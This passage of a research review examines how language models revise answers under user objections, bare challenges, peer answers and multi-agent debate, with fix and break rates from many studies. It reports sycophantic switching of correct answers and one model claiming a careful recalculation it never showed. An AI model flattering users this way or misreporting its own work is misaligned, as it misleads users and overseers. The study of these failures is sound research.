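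Unlike a test that challenges every answer, real users object more often to wrong answers than to correct ones. Suppose they object to 30% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, which makes an objection six times as likely after an error. If a model assigned its answer an 80% probability of being correct, the objection raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to 6:4, or a 60% probability. On a yes-or-no question, the model should then switch. A model that had learned from such users would change too many answers in a test that challenges all of them, even if it had no tendency to flatter. A broken answer is therefore weaker evidence of sycophancy than it first seems, unless the model has information about how reliable the objection is.

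In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. They then told it another model's answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could decide whether it agreed with Gemma.

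If a model has confidence k in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, the odds that the model's answer is correct become

k/(1 − k) × (1 − a)/a

These odds fall below 1 when k is less than a, so the model should switch only if it is less confident than the adviser is accurate. Gemma switched much more readily than that. These are the confidence levels below which it switched more than half the time, when the prompt did not show it its first answer:

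| Adviser's stated accuracy | Level at which it should switch | Level at which Gemma switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice provides no information, so the top row approximates a pure challenge. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

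Showing Gemma its first answer made it less likely to switch. After opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of its answers when the prompt hid its first answer, but only 39.2% when the prompt displayed it. With the answer displayed and no advice, it never switched, and its confidence was 21 points too high on average. With the answer hidden and opposing advice, its confidence was 30 points too low. When the prompt included both the answer and opposing advice, the two effects partly cancelled and the error was only 9 points. A moderate rate of change can therefore hide two large errors in opposite directions. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors attribute the behaviour to these same two biases.

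Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma kept the answers it could see. In an easy test of which number was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these planted errors 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time.

Whether low confidence makes a model more likely to revise an answer seems to depend on the challenge. Gemma was more likely to change its low-confidence answers. But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that when an objection includes an alternative answer, most trained chat models abandon high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

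Such findings depend on how researchers measure doubt. Sharma and colleagues reported that assistants changed their answers when challenged even after stating high confidence, but stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its words track whether it is right, while the confidence it reports tracks its readiness to commit to the answer. Asking a model about its own reply adds another bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

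### Opposing opinions and bare challenges

Huang and Zhang developed SycoLens, a method for measuring how models respond to different kinds of pushback. They used it to test eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The matching control leaves out only the user's line.

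They compared this design with 14 earlier ones. Several of those record whether a changed answer moves towards the truth, including Sinha's SycoBench-600, which tests seven models with twelve kinds of pushback, and Kim and Flanigan's test of moral judgment, which covers nine models. None of these also has a fully matched control.

One set of questions consisted of 240 short stories in which a narrator describes an action, and the model had to call it wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang did not assume that these questions have correct answers, so a change here is neither a fix nor a break. In some replays the user asserted the opposite verdict ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong"). In others the user only disputed the answer ("I don't think your answer is right"). With two possible verdicts, both lines imply the same thing, yet the models responded to them very differently:

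| Model | Extra changes after the opposing opinion | Extra changes after the bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten models, three versions of the opinion produced similar model rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and three versions of the challenge did too, at 0.88. But the average correlation between an opinion ranking and a challenge ranking was −0.01. The same pattern appeared with 80 new stories and reworded lines. A benchmark that uses only one kind of pushback therefore can't establish which model is the most sycophantic in general.

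Huang and Zhang measured each model's uncertainty by having it judge every story 21 times, without asking how sure it was. Both kinds of pushback moved uncertain verdicts by nearly 40 points more than unanimous ones, which had come out the same all 21 times. Uncertain verdicts should move more when a challenge carries no information, but some unanimous verdicts changed too. Sonnet 5 judged in all 21 attempts that it was acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, then switched to "wrong" when the user disagreed. The opposing opinion moved the model's unanimous verdicts by 17.5 points on average. Because most verdicts were unanimous, changes in them accounted for about half of the opinion's total effect in the three models it moved most.

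At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of 24,000 verdicts when the replay used its first recorded answer, and Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its verdicts. These results don't show whether either model would give up a wrong answer. The arithmetic questions could have tested this, but Opus 5 made too few errors on them, and Huang and Zhang did not run them on GPT-6 Astra.

The wording of the final question also affects how often a model appears to give way. A consistent model says "yes" to only one of the questions "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?", but under pressure, models drifted towards "no" on both. This drift was clear in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, while 9 drifted towards "yes". If a model has called an action acceptable and the user objects, a drift towards "no" looks like giving way when the evaluator then asks whether the action was acceptable,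 but like firmness when the evaluator asks whether it was wrong. Averaging the results from the two phrasings removes most of this bias, unless one of them is already at 0% or 100%.

Older models' changes were also lopsided, but the direction differed between models. On FlipFlop's legal task, 99.8% of Llama 2 7B's changes went from "yes" to "no", compared with 5.1% of GPT-4's.

The rankings under opinions and under challenges were also more similar with yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.65. Part of that agreement comes from the shared drift. The correlation was 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used only the phrasing in which drift cannot look like giving way.

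### Giving up wrong answers or right ones

Huang and Zhang wrote arithmetic questions with known answers to find out whether pushback leads to fixes or breaks. In each question, a simple program repeatedly adds one number to another or subtracts it, and the model has to answer whether the result after many rounds is above or below a given value. Because there are only two options, changing a wrong answer always fixes it.

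For each model, they compared how much the user's line increased changes to wrong answers and to correct ones. In terms of the rates used earlier, with F₀ and B₀ for the control, the difference is

(F − F₀) − (B − B₀)

Models tend to return to their usual answer whatever the user writes. The researchers gave equal weight to questions a model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, so that the effects of this tendency would roughly cancel out.

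| Model | Difference after the opposing opinion, with 95% interval | Difference after the bare challenge, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +51.1 (+35.4 to +64.8) | +65.2 (+56.6 to +73.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +34.6 (+10.6 to +56.0) | +6.2 (+1.2 to +12.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +26.2 (+12.3 to +41.7) | +29.2 (+15.2 to +44.2) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +22.1 (+13.0 to +32.3) | +31.4 (+24.8 to +36.8) |
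| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −16.5 (−24.7 to −7.5) | +4.3 (−6.2 to +15.3) |

Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than correct ones. Counting only how many answers changed would have made this look like a serious weakness. Sonnet 5 and the two Gemini models also gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, but their results rest on very few initially correct answers, very few initially wrong ones, or both.

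Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones after the opposing opinion. This negative difference may partly come from the control, because Haiku changed almost every answer after the opinion, and wrong answers that would have changed anyway left less for the opinion to add. The safest reading of this result is that Haiku showed no sign of telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the difference was +17.5 points, meaning that Haiku gave up wrong answers more readily, so the direction depended on the wording.

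The content of the replies explains much of the contrast. Huang and Zhang counted a reply as recomputing if it contained at least three intermediate values. Sonnet 4.6 recomputed in 15% of control replies, but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six polite forms of pushback. Between 85% and 94% of those recomputed replies ended with the correct answer. The polite pushback thus worked mainly as a request to check again. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43% of replies recomputed, and many more switched answers without any visible work, though the changes still favoured correct answers.

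Haiku 4.5 usually switched without recomputing. When its reply to the opposing opinion contained no visible work, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one example, the question was whether a result was above or below 93.5, and the correct result was 87. Haiku first answered "smaller", with a wrong value of 93. After the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation but showed no work and gave a new value of 94, which made the answer "larger".

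Written work can also make a model less likely to change its answer, whether or not the work is correct. The researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with texts of their own. When the text contained a full and correct derivation, pushback made Sonnet abandon 4 to 6 percentage points more of its correct answers, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave only the value and the verdict. The researchers then put an error into one round of the derivation and carried it through to a wrong result. Under the two challenges tested, Sonnet corrected this answer 29 and 41 points less often than a wrong value given without working. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, while it abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%. On new versions of the program, the faulty derivation again made Sonnet less likely to correct a wrong answer, but the benefit of the correct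 derivation was too uncertain to confirm.

### Short answers to factual questions

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found the opposite of Sonnet 4.6's result on short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then continued each conversation with different messages:

| User's message | Wrong answers fixed, of 81 | Correct answers broken, of 119 | Final accuracy |
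|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 4 (4.9%) | 12 (10.1%) | 55.5% |
| Challenge without an alternative | 12 (14.8%) | 71 (59.7%) | 30.0% |
| Challenge with the correct answer | 65 (80.2%) | 15 (12.6%) | 84.5% |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | 0 (0%) | 30 (25.2%) | 44.5% |

Compared with a plain request to repeat the answer, the empty challenge fixed 8 more errors and broke 59 more correct answers. It also broke more correct answers than a challenge that suggested a wrong answer, though the two messages differed in other wording too. When the user gave the correct answer, 15 correct answers seemed to break, mostly because the scoring program failed.

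The model's own confidence could help separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Tran asked it whether each first answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". This probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 85% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. The empty challenge still broke well over half of the correct answers. The model also seldom found the right answer when it changed a wrong one. Even if it changed only half of its 81 wrong answers, the repair rate was about 30%. Under the threshold rule, it should therefore have changed an answer only if the probability of an error was above 77%.

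Of 81 persistent errors, meaning those that survived one request to answer again, three more requests repaired only two, and starting a new conversation repaired none. Giving the model the correct answer, phrased in various ways, repaired 75% to 95%. Tran then replaced the answer with one sentence from a document about the question. Across four models, sentences that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors. Sentences that lacked it repaired at most 12% and broke as many as 70% of correct answers, so irrelevant evidence can do as much damage as an empty challenge.

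These results differ sharply from Lee's, where a bare challenge fixed 43.2% of Qwen3-4B's errors once the model had room for a long reply. One likely reason is that calculations are easier to check than names, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a name it doesn't know. Another likely reason is that Tran's questions called for short answers, which leave no room for a calculation.

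Tran's maths results suggest that short replies are part of the problem. On grade-school problems with short answers, "Try again" repaired only 10.3% of the errors that had survived an earlier request, although a model can check these problems. Giving the correct answer repaired only 43.7%. But room to write is not enough to make a model recompute. Haiku 4.5 had as much room as Sonnet 4.6 and the same checkable questions, but it mostly switched answers without recomputing. Sonnet seldom recomputed in the re-ask control, where it had the same room, so the challenge itself must have prompted much of its checking. Lee's experiment could not establish this because it had no re-ask control.

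The studies also differ in model size and answer format, and multiple-choice questions make it easier to find a replacement answer. None varied both checkability and reply length with the same model. A fair test would give one model the same bare challenge on recall and calculation questions, with short and long replies, and run a re-ask control for each combination.

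## Debate and exposure to other models' answers

When a user pushes back, the model often has only the user's word that its answer is wrong. In a debate among models, each one sees the others' answers and usually their reasoning. This may help a model correct a wrong answer, but it may also persuade it to abandon a correct one.

Du and colleagues proposed the usual debate protocol in 2023 to improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After one or more rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Du and colleagues reported gains on several reasoning tasks, but a vote on the first answers, without any discussion, explains much of the gain, according to a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that Hao and colleagues cite.

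### Individual changes and the group's vote

A majority vote can hide changes in individual answers or magnify them. Suppose five copies of a model answer ten questions. On nine questions, four copies are right and one is wrong. On the tenth, three are right and two are wrong. Discussion then fixes the nine lone errors and breaks one correct answer on the tenth question. Individual accuracy rises from 78% to 94%, but the group's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, because the nine fixes didn't change the result of any vote and the one broken answer reversed the vote on the tenth question.

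An evaluator therefore needs two pairs of fix and break rates, one for individual answers and one for the group. For the group, the first answer is the vote before discussion.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared these votes before and after two rounds of debate. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave them 100 questions from each of three sets, five times over. These are six of the ten groups:

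| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
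| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the changes are no larger than the standard errors, which range from about 1 to 4 points. Mistral's scores on MMLU are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so unreadable answers may explain some of its losses.

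Wynn and colleagues found that more individual answers changed from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. Models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group shared it. Average accuracy therefore fell, but the break rate was not necessarily higher than the fix rate. When 75% of answers start out correct, breaks outnumber fixes whenever the fix rate is less than three times the break rate. The study also had no re-ask control, so some of the answers might have changed without any debate.

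### Five copies of GPT-4o, with and without peers

Hao and colleagues did include such a control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answers each time: it reconsidered alone, saw the other four copies' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

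| Condition | Disputed answers changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| See peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| See answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Seeing peers' answers and reasoning raised individual accuracy by 3.7 points more than reconsidering alone did. But the vote was 77.35% accurate in both cases, and the full debate used 57% more tokens.

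Reconsidering alone fixed 130 of the group's wrong answers and broke 75 correct ones, a fix rate of about 11% and a break rate of 2%. The full debate, which added peer reasoning, got 107 questions right that reconsidering alone got wrong, but it also got 107 wrong that reconsidering alone got right, so the total number correct was the same. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a small benefit or a small loss remains possible. The experiment tested only one round of exchange among copies of one model, and longer debates or more varied groups may behave differently.

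To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that hadn't changed when a copy reconsidered alone. Of these, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw the others' answers. These switches fixed 349 wrong answers, broke 295 correct ones and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong answers. About 64% of the switches therefore ended in a wrong answer. (Most changed answers were also wrong in the debates that Nilayam and colleagues tested.)

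Re-asking a question once, unprompted, can't identify every unstable answer, because an answer that stayed the same once might change on another attempt. Some of the 960 switches may therefore be unrelated to peers.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that peers do more harm than good when they agree with one another. They gave four open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. In the baseline, three peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six peers chose either the correct answer or the same wrong one.

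| Model | Break rate, mixed peers → all wrong | Fix rate, mixed peers → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Overall, compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the break rate by 47.3 points, while unanimous correct peers raised the fix rate by 18.8. This difference is the main evidence for the paper's title, but it depends heavily on the mixed-peer baseline, in which three peers give the correct answer and no other answer gets more than one vote. A model that starts out wrong therefore already sees three correct peers and gains three more. The change is much larger for a model that starts out right, because it loses all three peers that gave its answer and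 sees six that give the same wrong one.

Comparing the final rates instead leaves a gap of 11.4 points (62.9% compared with 51.5%). For Qwen, the final rates slightly favour correction. For Mistral, even the increases favour correction, at 15.5 points for fixes and 9.6 for breaks. The questions also differ in difficulty, since a model's errors are usually on harder ones. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an answer without an explanation may be enough to create doubt but not to show a model why it was wrong.

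One of the paper's other results avoids the difference in difficulty. When a model's first answer was wrong, it switched to its six peers' answer 56.8% of the time if they all agreed on a wrong answer, and 51.5% of the time if they all agreed on the correct one. Sometimes the model had already given the peers' wrong answer and couldn't switch to it, so 56.8% probably understates their influence. This result supports the paper's conclusion better than the headline comparison does, though the gap is much smaller.

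Hao and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that models adopt correct peer answers more readily than wrong ones, though this result depends on the denominator. Peers broke 295 of the 1,466 correct answers that had survived solitary reconsideration (20.1%) and fixed 349 of the 1,811 wrong ones (19.3%). Measured this way, the two rates are almost equal.

But for 891 of those 1,811 wrong answers, the copy had no peer with a correct answer. Excluding them leaves 349 fixes out of 920, or 37.9%, which measures how readily a copy accepts a correct answer when one is available. The 19.3% rate matters more for deciding whether to run a debate, because it measures how often peers repair an error.

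Support from other copies also differs. A correct answer on a disputed question usually has more allies than a wrong one, and allies make a copy less likely to switch. Hao and colleagues therefore compared answers with equal support:

| Peers who share the copy's answer | Broken, answers only | Fixed, answers only | Broken, with reasoning | Fixed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
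| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The "fixed" columns cover only copies with at least one correct peer. When the copies see only answers, weighting the rows equally for both directions gives a break rate of about 24% and a fix rate of 33%. The 8.75-point gap has a 95% interval of 4.3 to 13.4 points.

The two studies' results are more alike in the top row, where no peer shared GPT-4o's answer, as in Qu and colleagues' unanimous conditions. There, GPT-4o gave up correct answers more often than it fixed wrong ones, and peer reasoning widened the gap. At every higher level of support, copies fixed wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones.

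In the GPT-4o debates, only 98 of the 1,466 correct answers had no support from peers, and only 205 of the 1,811 wrong answers faced a majority of correct peers. In a further test, Hao and colleagues gave copies with wrong answers different numbers of correct peers out of four. The share of answers that became correct was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a debate often lacks a correct majority in the cases where it would help most.

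### What makes a peer persuasive

In the main GPT-4o experiment, adding reasoning to peers' answers made the copies more likely to switch but not clearly better at choosing when to switch. It raised the equal-support fix rate from 33.1% to 40.4% and the break rate from about 24.4% to 32.1%. If the reasoning had helped the copies judge their peers, the fix rate should have risen more than the break rate, but both rose by between 7 and 8 points.

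Hao and colleagues also directly tested the effect of wrong explanations, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead on them. They assigned each model a correct earlier answer and showed it one peer's wrong answer. Adding a plausible explanation raised the rate at which the model adopted that answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The experiment didn't include correct explanations for models that started out wrong, so it doesn't measure how often explanations help fix errors.

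Job titles also influence models. Qu and colleagues labelled some peers with roles such as "team leader". As they raised the number of titled peers from one to five, models became about 30 points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was correct and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. Titles that carry no information about accuracy can't improve discrimination, because they don't help a model tell correct answers from wrong ones.

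### Advice addressed to one model

In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that in ordinary debate, models see their peers' answers but don't have to examine any particular one. Their method, TrueMAD, adds a step before each revision in which every model writes separate advice to each of the others. The advice may support the recipient's answer, point out an error or ask a question. Each model then revises its answer after seeing the advice it received and all the models' answers.

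In the experiment, four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B answered each question and then revised their answers over four rounds. The questions came from AIME (a high-school maths competition), GPQA Diamond and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Compared with ordinary debate, the advice raised individual accuracy by an average of 3.62 points and majority accuracy by 3.52.

Bao and colleagues compare recovery with overturning by dividing the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct in the next round by the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong. This ratio is F/B, pooled over rounds. The last two rows of the table are new calculations. The final row uses p/(1 − p), the ratio that independent fresh answers would produce at the same accuracy.

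| | AIME | GPQA Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy, ordinary debate → with advice | 29.8% → 35.4% | 54.1% → 58.0% | 77.9% → 79.3% |
| F/B | 0.85 → 1.96 | 1.28 → 1.65 | 4.31 → 4.81 |
| Break-even accuracy | 46% → 66% | 56% → 62% | 81% → 83% |
| F/B expected from fresh answers | 0.42 → 0.55 | 1.18 → 1.38 | 3.52 → 3.83 |

When only 30% of answers are correct, a ratio above 0.42 is enough to raise accuracy. The ratio of 0.85 on AIME is well above that, though Bao and colleagues treat it as unfavourable because it is below 1. Ordinary debate did raise accuracy slightly, from 27.7% after the first revision to 29.8% after the last. On TruthfulQA the ratio is above 4, but fresh answers alone would give about 3.5.

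The ratio also doesn't show how large the two rates are. A procedure that fixes 2% of errors and breaks 1% of correct answers has the same ratio as one that fixes 60% and breaks 30%. A stricter criterion alone can raise the ratio, as the calculation for Llama on BoolQ showed.

The advice helped more when few of the four copies started out right than when most did. Where at most one started out right, the advice raised final individual accuracy from 7.6% to 14.7% on AIME, from 9.8% to 17.2% on GPQA Diamond and from 6.6% to 15.7% on TruthfulQA. Where at least three did, it changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 points. The gain apparently came mainly from spreading corrections, since ordinary debate already preserved most correct majorities.

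With four copies and five rounds, ordinary debate takes 20 model calls, and TrueMAD's advice adds 48 more. Bao and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of extra calls. One used them for general notes about the group's answers, and the other had each copy criticize its own answer. TrueMAD beat these controls by an average of 2.57 and 3.19 points, respectively. On AIME, however, TrueMAD scored 35.4% and self-criticism 33.3%, and each method was run only three times on 90 problems. The methods also started from different first answers. Comparing TrueMAD with a simple vote among 68 independent answers would show whether debate makes better use of the calls.

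### Models that judge together

Models can also use debate to revise their verdicts on others' work. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The judges could see a reference answer. In the debates, three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds.

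All seven groups with the standard length limit scored below their strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy, and the largest loss in any group was 3.29 points. Each result covers 64,824 judgments, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses. Discussion may not be the only cause, though, because groups of different models included weaker judges, and groups of identical models used higher temperatures for two of the three copies. Laddha and colleagues compare only final accuracy with that of a single judge, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from weaker first verdicts and how much from correct verdicts that became wrong during discussion.

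Judges in a group also tend to join the majority when they change their verdicts. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) recorded 270 changed verdicts in cases where a judge's six peers had a clear majority. In 260 of them (96.3%), the judge moved towards that majority. For every judge, invented peer opinions changed verdicts at least as often as real ones. The 96.3% doesn't measure how often judges fixed errors or broke correct verdicts, because a move towards the majority is a correction whenever the majority is right.

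Carro and colleagues measured changes away from and toward the correct verdict separately. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judges, true or false background beliefs, then had them read a debate and discuss it in panels. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave up the correct verdict 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with false beliefs adopted the correct verdict 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

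Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse. In panels of seven, 11.1% of outnumbered judges who held the correct verdict gave it up, while 27.8% of outnumbered judges who held the wrong verdict switched to the correct one. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Mixed groups did poorly in many of Wynn and colleagues' debates, where they often combined strong models with much weaker ones. Mixing models may help when they are similarly capable and make different mistakes, but neither study tested this directly.

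### A judge who hears two sides

Many studies of debate as oversight record the judge's verdict only after the debate. Carro and colleagues explain that these studies compare judges who read a debate with judges who answer the question directly, which gives only the net effect. Kenton and colleagues used that design in 2024 and found that debate did not consistently beat direct answers when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

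Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recorded both verdicts. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true. The judges then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides, or a single copy that argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. Afterwards they judged the claim again. The published accuracies and rates of change are enough to recover the counts:

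| | Two debaters | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts fixed | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) |
| Correct verdicts broken | 43 of 283 (15.2%) | 85 of 275 (30.9%) |
| Accuracy | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| d′ | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Debate fixed no more errors than the single adviser did, and its whole advantage came from breaking half as many correct verdicts. A stricter criterion for changing a verdict would have lowered both rates, so the judges must have become better at telling when their first verdict was wrong. The advantage was largest among judges with mainstream views, who abandoned 13.4% of their correct verdicts after a debate and 36.1% after hearing one adviser. Each judge assessed several claims, so the results are less certain than they would be if the 896 sessions were independent.

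The adviser's rates depend on how often it argues for the correct answer. The judge switched in 62 of 83 sessions when the adviser opposed a wrong verdict, and in 71 of 140 when it opposed a correct one. An adviser that was usually correct would therefore have fixed more verdicts and broken fewer, and might have matched or beaten the debate.

Carro and colleagues found a larger gain for people judging unfamiliar scientific and technological claims. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a net gain of 15 among 92 judges. At least 15 of the 54 judges who were initially wrong must have corrected themselves, a fix rate of at least 28%. The break rate can't be determined from the net gain alone.

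Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The results for people differed partly because they started with lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose them so that about half held a false belief about the topic. At the people's starting accuracy of 41.3%, debate helps if the fix rate is more than 0.7 times the break rate, but at Claude Sonnet 4's 85.3%, the fix rate has to be nearly six times the break rate.

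Giving the AI judges true or false beliefs lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%, which makes the comparison fairer. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points and GPT-4o gained 7.1, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among the Claude judges given false beliefs and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those given true ones. Debate moved both groups further towards the beliefs in their instructions. They may have been obeying the prompt more than failing to follow the arguments.

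Final accuracy alone would hide most of these differences. The single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, yet the judges reversed 164 of their 448 verdicts, 85 of them from correct to incorrect. If a developer used the final verdicts to train the adviser, many of those 85 would reward it for successfully defending a falsehood. Asking judges for a verdict before the debate reveals these reversals, but it may also make them more reluctant to change their minds. An evaluator can check for that by leaving out the first verdict for a random half of the judges and comparing the two groups' final accuracy.

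## Which studies report both sides, and where their methods stand

A reader can judge a revision procedure only if the paper reports enough counts. The table below covers sixteen studies, four from each setup, but they are not a random sample. The five from 2023 to 2025 are included for their influence. Most of the eleven from 2026 are included because they track individual answers through revision, so the table probably makes current practice look better than it is.

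Two of the sixteen studies are new here. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models with a simulated user who argues for a wrong answer when the model is right and for the right answer when the model is wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, replacing the user with invented peers who all agree with each other.

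The last column shows whether a study measured the same procedure at two or more settings that should change how readily it revises an answer. "Chart" means the paper shows the split only in a graph, and "part" means it gives the split for only some results or conditions. "Flags" means the researchers counted verdicts but not what then happened to the answers. "By design" means they set the mix of correct and wrong first answers themselves.

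| Setup | Study | Initial accuracy | Fixes | Breaks | Miscorrections | Re-ask control | Several settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Huang and colleagues, 2023 | yes | chart | chart | chart | no | no |
| Self-correction | Yang and colleagues, *Confidence v.s. Critique*, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | no | part | yes |
| Self-correction | *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, 2026 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
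| Self-correction | Zhang, 2026 | yes | part | part | no | no | chart |
| Critique | McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | by design | flags | no | n/a | n/a | flags |
| Critique | Jin and Chen, 2026 | by design | flags | flags | n/a | n/a | flags |
| Critique | Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026 | by design | flags | flags | n/a | n/a | flags |
| Critique | Tanveer, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pushback | Laban and colleagues, 2023 | yes | part | yes | no | no | yes |
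| Pushback | Lee, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Pushback | Basta and colleagues, 2026 | by design | yes | yes | part | yes | yes |
| Pushback | Huang and Zhang, 2026 | part | part | part | n/a | yes | yes |
| Debate and peers | Wynn and colleagues, 2025 | yes | chart | chart | no | no | chart |
| Debate and peers | Reitich, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | part | part |
| Debate and peers | Hao and colleagues, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | part |
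| Debate and peers | Hussain and Nielbo, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

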